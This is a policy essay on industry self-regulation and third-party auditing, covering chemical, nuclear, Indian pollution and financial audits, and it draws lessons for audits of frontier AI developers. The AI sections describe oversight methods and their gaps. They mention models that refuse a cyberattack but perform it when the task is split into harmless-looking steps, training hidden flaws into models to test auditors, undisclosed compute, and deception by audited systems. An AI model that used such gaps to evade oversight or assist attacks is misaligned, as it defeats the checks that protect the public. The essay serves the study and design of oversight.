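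Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The programme did not require an outside check. The association could expel a company, but when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked, it had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

They used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, in which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and each narrow sector, they then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit:

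relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from size and sector

A positive number means that a facility is dirtier than its peers. A company's score is the average of its facilities' numbers, weighted by size. The test is whether members' scores improved faster than other companies' scores.

Members started out dirtier than similar companies and, in the main analysis, improved more slowly. When King and Lenox instead compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison could use data only from companies that joined late or left early, since the others never changed status. They are therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, and more confident that it did not make them better. They also note that members may have reported emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look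 dirtier than they were.

Some companies may have joined the association to protect their reputations. Membership made careful and careless companies look alike from outside, and a company could cite it in its defense after an accident. One board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

The programme may, however, have reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. In slides on the study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that the programme prevented about three serious accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a fall of 69%.

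Member plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. The benefit of membership appears only after a statistical correction for the likelihood that riskier companies join. The correction relies on a rule that forced some companies to cut certain air pollutants. Those companies had to change less to join a programme that also asked for pollution cuts, and the researchers assume that the rule did not directly affect accidents.

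The estimate is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the model's predictions are inconsistent. Without the programme, it predicts 4.3 accidents of all kinds per 100 member plants, but 6.7 of the kinds most closely related to the programme's codes. The second group is part of the first, so it cannot be larger. The programme may well have reduced accidents, but the 69% figure deserves little trust.

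Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a plausible explanation for why accidents might fall when pollution did not. Preventing accidents saves a company money on liability and insurance, and depends largely on managers paying attention. Cutting pollution that the law allows often takes expensive new equipment and earns the company nothing. Peer pressure may be enough to make companies take steps that are already nearly worthwhile for them.

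From 2005 the association required members to obtain certification from an outside auditor. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. He also cites a government report that found his study with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

Later evidence is less encouraging. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) used data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 to compare members with non-members before and after the change. They found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covers 821 plants over the same years and reports no discernible effect on emissions.

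Serious accidents are rare, so the first of these studies could have missed a modest improvement. The emissions result is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because plants report emissions every year. One likely reason for that result is that an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste even if its waste stays the same.

### Why INPO looks more successful

Part of the difference between the two programmes may come from how people have judged them. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the chemical industry fell by nearly half during the period King and Lenox studied. If every chemical company had belonged to Responsible Care, as every nuclear utility belongs to INPO, nobody could have compared members with outsiders, and the programme might now be credited with that decline.

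There are still good reasons to expect INPO to work better than Responsible Care. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credited INPO with reducing the risk of accidents. Rees noted that INPO had few members, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO's 26 chief executives see each other's grades, so a bad grade is a lasting embarrassment. Responsible Care had five or six times as many members in the 1990s, and they assessed themselves.

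Nuclear utilities also have an unusually strong reason to care about each other's plants. Another accident like Three Mile Island could turn the public against all of them. And under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must help pay if the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance of the plant where it happened. Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and argues that it led the industry to create INPO.

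Chemical companies shared a reputation but did not pay for each other's accidents. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to others after a major crisis in the industry, and less harm once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. The programme may therefore have succeeded for the companies, but if another company's accident no longer hurts them much, they have less reason to press that company to operate safely.

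The regulator probably matters most. INPO warned Philadelphia Electric for more than two years, but the company changed course only after the NRC closed Peach Bottom. INPO seldom needs to call on the NRC openly. King and Lenox count two cases by 2000 in which it had chosen to show the agency its own assessment of a plant. But because INPO can do so, its private warnings carry more weight. The National Commission draws a similar lesson from finance. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission began letting large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the voluntary programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed".

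Some of these conditions are now weakening. An NRC plan would cut routine inspection procedures from 47 to 30, and since July 2025 the agency's inspectors have used minimum sample sizes. In September 2026 the agency proposed a wider overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. Start-ups with competing reactor designs are also entering the industry and want to protect their intellectual property. INPO is writing nondisclosure agreements so it can talk to some of them, and has had little contact with others.

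### Whether AI companies could do the same

Frontier AI has few enough companies that INPO's private meeting, where chief executives must explain poor ratings to their peers, could work there too. But having so few companies also makes it harder to share failures anonymously. INPO can remove a plant's name from a report about a broken pump because dozens of sites might have had the same problem. Frontier developers know roughly what the others are building, so most readers would guess which company a report described.

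Competition is the larger obstacle. INPO borrows many of its inspectors from other utilities, which historically had little to lose by letting them in. An engineer from a rival AI company who spent two weeks watching training runs would leave with valuable secrets. Even a report of a failed run could show competitors which methods to avoid. An AI version of INPO would probably need permanent inspectors who are barred from joining a competitor for some time, and it would lose some of the current expertise that visiting peers bring. Antitrust law is also a difficulty because, as King and Lenox point out, it often limits how far a trade association can penalise its members. This would also affect the industry body AI companies are now planning.

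AI developers have only a partial stake in each other's safety. A serious accident at one company could bring strict rules for all of them, but it could also send that company's customers to its rivals. No law makes one AI developer help pay for another's accident, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear plant operators. Congress could give developers a direct financial reason to want each other inspected by requiring them to pay into a common fund for damage beyond any one company's insurance.

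Insurance could also help, because an insurer that receives every inspection report can raise the premium without waiting for a prosecutor or a vote. Nearly every lapse that inspectors caught would then be penalized, which brings d close to 1. In the earlier example, monitoring every training run cost a company $6 million a year more than it was worth to the company. If inspectors caught 80% of lapses, the premium would have to rise by more than $7.5 million per caught lapse to make monitoring worthwhile. An increase that large would be possible only on a very large policy.

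Some insurers already sell cover for errors by AI products, while others have tried to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Neither group is pricing the risk of a catastrophe. Insurers have almost no record of large losses, and a new model can make last year's inspection out of date. Demand is also uncertain, because an AI company that could never pay for the worst harm it might cause has little reason to insure against it, whereas reactor owners are required by law to carry insurance. Peach Bottom is another reason not to expect too much of insurers, since operators there fell asleep on duty even though the plant's insurer had a right to INPO's reports.

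The biggest gap is that AI has no American regulator that can act when peer review fails. The NRC could close Peach Bottom because a reactor needs a federal licence to run. No US agency licenses frontier models, so an AI version of INPO would have to rely on persuasion to move a defensive chief executive, and persuasion failed at Peach Bottom until the NRC acted.

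## Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

Responsible Care's results barely changed after it brought in outside auditors. In most industries, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

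### The old system

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and reported to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

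The rules included safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could take away the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. It could also close a plant that filed no report and disconnect its water and electricity.

On average, though, plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably reported measurements they had never taken. The board considered the reports unreliable and gave them only a cursory review. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to scrap the scheme, arguing that the board did nothing with the reports. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), the court refused in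 2010 and told the board to make sure audit data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office".

### Four changes

The experiment included all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that qualified for these private audits. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the researchers randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

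1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. These colleges never audited the plants in the study.
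4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest sign of false reporting was in the readings for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit. Those readings could have been accurate, since a plant that wants to save money might clean its smoke just enough to comply. To check, the researchers sent the engineering colleges to some of the old-system plants too, without telling the auditors in advance.

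| Share of particulate readings just below the limit | Auditors | Repeat visits |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of particulate readings were over the limit, but the repeat visits found that 59% were. The repeat visits also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor who makes up a reading has little reason to make it very low, because a figure slightly below the limit is enough to avoid attention.

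Across all pollutants, repeat visits to old-system plants found 56% of readings within the limits, while auditors reported nearly 85%. The new system reduced this 29-percentage-point gap by about 80%, but it did not end false reporting, as the 39% in the table shows.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit at a new-system plant than at an old-system one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding auditors who were more honest.

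### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant. They argue against capping because these plants had records of violations and other high readings.

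The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, many of which probably became cleaner without meeting the limits. A likely reason is that the board rarely imposed severe penalties for smaller violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit. In the adoption formula, honest audits raised q for every plant, but d × S was large enough to change behaviour only for the worst polluters.

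Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They call these figures far from definitive.

### What the experiment could not separate

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. If auditors received more money but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra and continue inventing numbers. Repeat visits would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. And a randomly chosen auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of sampling would still have to skimp on it.

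The evidence is weaker for two of the changes, the accuracy bonus and the checks on auditors' readings. Reported pollution at new-system plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, just as the bonus began, but this is a comparison over time, so something else could have caused the jump. Old-system auditors reported more accurately soon after an unexpected check of one of their readings.

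The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that over a longer period, the people making the repeat visits might start colluding with the auditors.

### What the regulator did with better information

A later paper by the same group, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and Pande, 2018), found that the board concentrated its inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. In simulations, the inspections the board chose to make reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The board did this with poor information about which plants were polluting, which suggested that better monitoring would help.

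The board soon got much better information. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, studied devices that continuously measure the particulates in a plant's chimney. A randomly chosen group of plants in Surat sent their readings to the board. Each week the board sent automatic warnings to the worst performers. It followed up with letters, then meetings, and finally an inspection if a plant remained among the worst performers for four weeks. But the board could not punish a plant based on the device's readings. It first had to take a sample by hand.

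These plants did not pollute less than the comparison group. EPIC India, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reports that the board sent more letters and warnings, and that pollution fell in both groups. The comparison plants were installing the same devices and may have cleaned up early because they expected the board to see their readings soon. The study was also small enough to miss a modest effect. Still, the result matches what the adoption formula predicts when q rises and d stays low.

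The devices proved more useful once their readings had financial consequences. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (2023), by Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, describes a market in which 162 randomly chosen plants in Surat needed a permit for every kilogram of particulates they emitted. Two plants were short of permits at the end of the first period, and the board charged them twice the maximum permit price for each missing one. Compliance was almost perfect after that. Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30% less than 155 others that had the same devices but stayed under the old rules. Besides changing enforcement, the market limited total emissions instead of concentrations, and the board tightened the cap over time.

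The audit reform became policy. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that has assigned auditors at random across Gujarat since 2015, with plants paying a fixed fee. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment. But the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and one clause still mentions audits that a project's owner assigns. If that clause lets owners pick their own auditors, it would undo much of the reform.

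### Credit ratings before 2008

Defenders of the usual arrangement often argue that auditors need a good reputation, and there is some support for this even in Gujarat. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that some auditors in the old system did good work. These auditors appeared to earn more, although the estimates are imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. Most of the market was still unreliable.

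Credit-rating agencies had more to lose than the auditors in Gujarat. These companies grade bonds and other debts by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the largest earn their fees from the issuers that sell the debt. An issuer that disliked one agency's grade could hire another. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top grades to many securities built from risky mortgages, and those securities later collapsed.

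*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* cites two studies that link lenient ratings to this business interest. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and one that investors pay. The ratings differed most when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

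Ratings were only one cause of the crisis, and no experiment has isolated the effect of who paid for them. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for ratings upfront, which makes their fees less dependent on whether the issuer likes the result. Congress later restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they rate. After these reforms, issuers still chose and paid their agency. As of 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of.

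### A common fund for AI assessment

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reports that the audited company pays for most outside audits of algorithms, as in Gujarat's old system. The paper grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is for a company that reviews itself, and the highest is for an auditor that has enforceable rights of access and is appointed and paid by another party.

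The common fund proposed in Tech Policy Press in 2025 would move frontier AI closer to that grade. Leading companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set qualifications for assessors, and choose and pay them. Assessors would have to switch companies after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel.

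The Gujarat experiment supports only part of this plan. Its central pool held money raised for the study, so the audited plants contributed nothing. If AI companies contributed to the proposed fund voluntarily, one that disliked its assessor could threaten to leave. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Gujarat's statewide scheme, in which plants pay a fixed fee but cannot choose the auditor, is a closer precedent, but J-PAL reports no measured effect on pollution from that version.

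The fund would also choose assessors by judgement, whereas Gujarat used a lottery. Judgement helps match specialists to the work, since an expert in biological weapons may know little about protecting model weights. But it gives companies someone to lobby. The fund could get most of the benefits of both methods by drawing at random from the assessors qualified for each task.

More importantly, the plan does not specify how the fund would measure assessors' accuracy. Under a flat fee, a careless assessor earns as much as a careful one, so without something like the repeat visits in Gujarat, assessors might be independent but still do poor work.

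### Checking an AI auditor's accuracy

Repeat visits worked in Gujarat because two competent people who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. Two competent testers of an AI model may get different results, because those depend heavily on the testers' tools, budget and persistence. If the fund paid assessors for agreeing with a second tester, it would pay less to an assessor who correctly found a dangerous ability that the second tester missed.

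The Gujarat method suits practices that leave records, such as monitoring training runs, because a second team can recheck a random sample. For harder questions, it may work better to change something deliberately and see whether the inspector reports it, an idea that Duflo and colleagues take from the economist David Rahman. An overseer could train a hidden flaw into a model before giving it to an assessor, or remove some entries from a copy of the monitoring logs. This would test the assessor's skill without anyone having to know the risk of the company's real model. It would not show whether the assessor could find flaws that nobody had thought to plant.

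As at Davis-Besse, a second check loses value when both checkers make the same mistakes. If auditors A and B miss a fault with probabilities pA and pB, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then the chance that both miss it is

pA × pB + ρ × √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it checks is likely to share its blind spots. As auditors hand more of their work to AI models, the fund would need to know which model each auditor uses, as well as who pays the auditor.

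### Few companies and few auditors

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and few groups able to audit them, so a lottery would have far fewer possible pairings. If only four groups were qualified and two had recent ties to the developer, the lottery could choose only between the other two, and the developer could get to know both before the audit.

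Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool of auditors further. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that recent employees of a frontier company could do narrow technical work as subcontractors, while lead auditors would have no direct financial stake in the company. That seems sensible, as long as the subcontractors do not decide what goes into the report.

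Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for similar situations, such as when an auditor has to learn a company's accounts. A term of several years would suit frontier AI too, as long as the developer could not end it early. Having few auditors might also make each one more protective of its reputation, but the example of the rating agencies shows that concern for reputation is not enough.

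Random assignment also doesn't stop companies from refusing an audit. In each year of the experiment, about 30% of plants filed no report, even though they could legally be closed for it. Some had already shut down or had reason to think they were exempt, but the results suggest that especially dirty plants under the old system were less likely to file. A voluntary AI fund could likewise lose the companies that most need scrutiny. India's national rules let government-assigned auditors enter a site, take samples and obtain documents. An AI assessment fund would need a similar law to get its assessors into companies.

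## Financial auditing and the proposal to copy it for AI

Financial auditors have much of what AI assessors lack. The law requires public companies to hire them and give them access to confidential records, and outside investors rely on their opinions.

The auditing profession developed in the 19th century, when investors began putting money into distant businesses, notably American railroads, that they could not inspect themselves. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress required companies that sold shares to the public to publish audited accounts. The companies chose and paid their auditors, and the profession largely regulated itself, with the big audit firms reviewing one another's work.

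An auditor offers "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no errors large enough to mislead investors. Many people take a clean audit to mean there was no fraud, which is more than auditors promise. Accountants call this the expectations gap.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. It had moved debts and losses into partnerships, some run by its own finance chief. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts every year.

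Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. *Frontier AI Auditing* recounts that the consulting left Andersen auditing work it had helped design, and that the firm's internal incentives favoured keeping the client happy. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's in-house accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Peer review didn't help either, as Deloitte gave Andersen's quality controls a clean report within weeks of Enron's collapse.

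*Frontier AI Auditing* treats Enron as a warning against relying on a few large clients, and mentions rules elsewhere that cap any one client at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Enron's fees were far below those limits, at well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. The pressure fell on Andersen's partners in Houston, for whom Enron was an enormous client. A rule to address that pressure would cover how a firm pays and promotes the people who run each audit.

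Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies, which reduced the Big Five accounting firms to four. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

### What the 2002 law changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 ended the auditing profession's self-policing by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Firms must register with the board before auditing public companies. The board writes the auditing rules, inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and can fine firms or bar them from this work. Public companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so audit firms cannot withhold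 funding over findings they dislike.

The Act also bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. The partner in charge must give up the account after five years.

A committee of the company's independent directors now hires, pays and supervises the auditor, which managers used to do. The committee must also give staff a confidential way to complain about the accounts. The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the accounts, and knowingly certifying false ones is a crime. The audited company still pays the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system, but the managers whose work is being audited have less control over that pay.

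### Did inspections improve audits?

The PCAOB's inspectors examine some of each firm's audits. They record a serious deficiency when the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion, though the accounts may be right.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Flook (2026) gives the 2025 rates by firm: 5% at both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% at PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% at KPMG. The rates were much higher at two smaller firms, BDO (34%) and Grant Thornton (33%).

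These rates come from small numbers of audits. The PricewaterhouseCoopers figure represents six bad audits out of 64, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, so three more would have raised it to 14%. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the profession's trade body, warns against reading the results as a full assessment of a firm.

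The combined drop from 20% to 8% is too large to dismiss as chance, but it is suspicious because, as CLS Blue Sky Blog points out, improvement would be expected to slow as the rate approaches zero, and it sped up. Auditors may have become more careful, or inspectors more lenient. The board had mostly new members by the time it published the 2025 results, so it may have changed what it counts as a deficiency. A second team could determine which explanation is right by re-examining a random sample of the same audits, as was done in the repeat visits in Gujarat.

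In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a board member argues that if rising deficiency rates once justified a bigger budget and staff, falling rates should justify smaller ones. A board that accepts this reasoning has a financial reason to find faults, though it also has a reason to find fewer if its political overseers want it to shrink.

Better evidence comes from comparing foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. For years some governments, including China's, refused to let the board inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. In a 2016 paper, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' earnings also showed fewer signs of manipulation.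 Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that auditors work more carefully when someone may check them.

The board has cut the fee that funds it by 18.4%, to $306 million, and roughly halved its members' pay, according to Canadian Accountant, which adds that the SEC reportedly wants further cuts. The board had about 500 staff examining audits last December and plans to reduce that number substantially. These cuts came too late to explain the 2025 inspection results, but they could affect later ones.

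Enforcement has fallen too. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 37 completed actions in 2025, 27% fewer than the year before. Legislation in Congress proposed abolishing the board, but the SEC approved its budget. In June 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans to revamp the inspections. In the adoption formula, the government is lowering both q and d for auditors while AI researchers are presenting the board as a model.

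### The proposal for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, has 48 authors, led by Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which he co-founded, as a nonprofit think tank working out how to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI is also helping to write auditing standards. The Decoder reports that it has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Several co-authors work for organisations that could carry out the audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, so they have an interest in the proposal being adopted.

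The auditor would use confidential information to verify the company's claims about safety and security. It would also judge the company's systems and practices against outside standards, because otherwise a company that claims almost nothing would pass easily.

The audit would cover misuse by criminals or hostile states, AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. It would leave out broad social changes, such as people losing skills they no longer practise. The proposal focuses on companies that keep their model weights private, since anyone can copy and alter an open model.

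Its most useful argument is that auditors should examine the whole company. A company might have a well-guarded public chatbot and a more capable internal model with few restrictions. An audit of the chatbot alone would be accurate about the chatbot but misleading about the company. The chatbot can also change after the audit if an engineer loosens a filter or connects a new tool. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, a model might refuse to plan a cyberattack but carry out each step when another program splits the work into harmless-looking tasks. The chatbot's safeguards also do nothing if a thief copies the model's weights from a poorly protected research server.

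Under the proposal, auditors would examine computing hardware and management as well as models. They would review slow-changing matters such as company culture once or twice a year and again after a major release or incident, and use software to monitor settings that change daily. A conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* would have every report state one of four AI Assurance Levels. The cost estimates are very rough.

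| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; the company's other systems | Possible now |
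| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view inside several systems; samples of training logs; computing records; interviews across teams | Problems outside the samples; deliberate concealment | By mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, staff and records, with live monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Perhaps early 2027, with investment |
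| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and surprise inspections by separate teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027, with investment |

The proposal recommends level 1 audits for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 audits for the most advanced. It counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits. The dates for the higher levels look optimistic, since the same paper describes level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as infeasible with present methods. Level 3 would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, and nobody has set up a way to do that yet.

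### One claim at each level

Suppose a company claims that it monitored every training run above 10,000 chip-hours last year. (One chip running for one hour is a chip-hour.)

At level 1, the auditor reads the monitoring policy, interviews a few key staff and obtains a signed statement from management. The audit could expose a policy that contradicts the claim, but if the policy looks sound, the auditor is mostly taking the company's word.

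At level 2, the auditor can compare a sample of runs with the monitor's logs. Suppose the company lists 400 runs and eight of them went unmonitored. A random sample of 50 has a 66% chance of including at least one of the eight, and a sample of 100 has a 90% chance. But if the company left those eight runs off its list, no sample from the list will include them.

Level 3 deals with this by accounting for all the company's computing power. A company with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours available in a year. Suppose the listed runs, customer use and recorded idle time add up to 850 million. The missing 26 million might be measurement error or an undisclosed run. This gap is only 3% of the total, but it could hide 2,600 runs of the size the claim covers. The auditor could rule out a secret run larger than the gap but could not confirm the claim as the company worded it. *Frontier AI Auditing*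 therefore limits its example of a level 3 conclusion to undisclosed runs above an agreed size.

At level 4, the auditor also assumes that the company may have rigged the meters or may own chips it never declared. Inspectors would arrive at short notice, take some chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. This resembles how arms treaties are verified, and its intended uses include checking an agreement between the United States and China.

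### Four obstacles

The first obstacle the proposal identifies is keeping audits rigorous. Companies may learn to satisfy a fixed checklist without becoming safer, while loose standards would let them shop for a lenient auditor. The proposal recommends a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB to accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation when it is poor. To prevent capture, its board would include significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members. Recent cuts to the PCAOB show why relying on one government is risky, but a body that answers to several may struggle to persuade any of them to give it the power to punish.

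There are also too few auditors. The authors estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. They propose training academics and combining specialist groups with large accounting or security firms. Auditors may also avoid the riskiest models for fear of lawsuits that could cost far more than their fees, so the authors suggest limited legal protection for those who follow good practice. That protection would have to be narrow, because the threat of being sued helps deter auditors from being careless.

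A shortage of auditors also weakens a regulator's threat to shut one down. In 2017 every company in the S&P 500 used a Big Four auditor, so closing one of the four would have left many large companies with few alternatives. An AI oversight body that had only three or four qualified audit firms to rely on would face the same problem from the start.

Getting companies to accept audits is also difficult. Business customers and insurers could demand them, and under the proposal, governments would require audits of AI systems they buy for sensitive uses such as health and defence. Such pressure has little effect on a company like Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise selling products. Some US states have begun to write audits into law.

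The remaining obstacle is technical. At the higher levels, auditors have to establish that nothing important is missing from what they see, which is hard because someone can carry model weights out of a building on a USB stick. They also need to inspect secrets without creating new ways for them to leak. Cryptography may help. For example, a zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. In a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, secure hardware hid the model from the tester and the test from the company, but only for small systems that were not in commercial use.

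### Checking a company against its own framework

A less demanding option is to check only whether a company keeps its own promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which Brundage also co-wrote, describes how an outsider could check a developer against its published safety framework. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

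The reviewer first has to turn broad promises into specific checks. For example, a company might promise that its safety case (the documented argument that a model is safe enough) will stay accurate after release. The reviewer could check whether two named employees are responsible for it, whether staff re-examine the possible threats every quarter, and whether the company holds a meeting after each release. A company could pass all of these checks and still have an inaccurate safety case. Responsible Care's audits probably had the same weakness.

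Homewood and colleagues find that the Big Four know how to run reviews and protect secrets but know little about frontier AI, while evaluation groups such as METR have the opposite strengths, so they suggest pairing the two. They treat leaks as a serious risk, citing research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

In the minimalist version of the proposal, a Big Four firm would review high-level material such as organisation charts and board minutes. The company would announce that the review had happened, but would not have to delay anything if it failed the review. This might be a reasonable trial run, but it gives outsiders almost no reason for confidence. The comprehensive version is much stronger. It would require yearly reviews that use technical records, and a published summary. The company would also have to delay some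 releases until it fixed failures in key areas.

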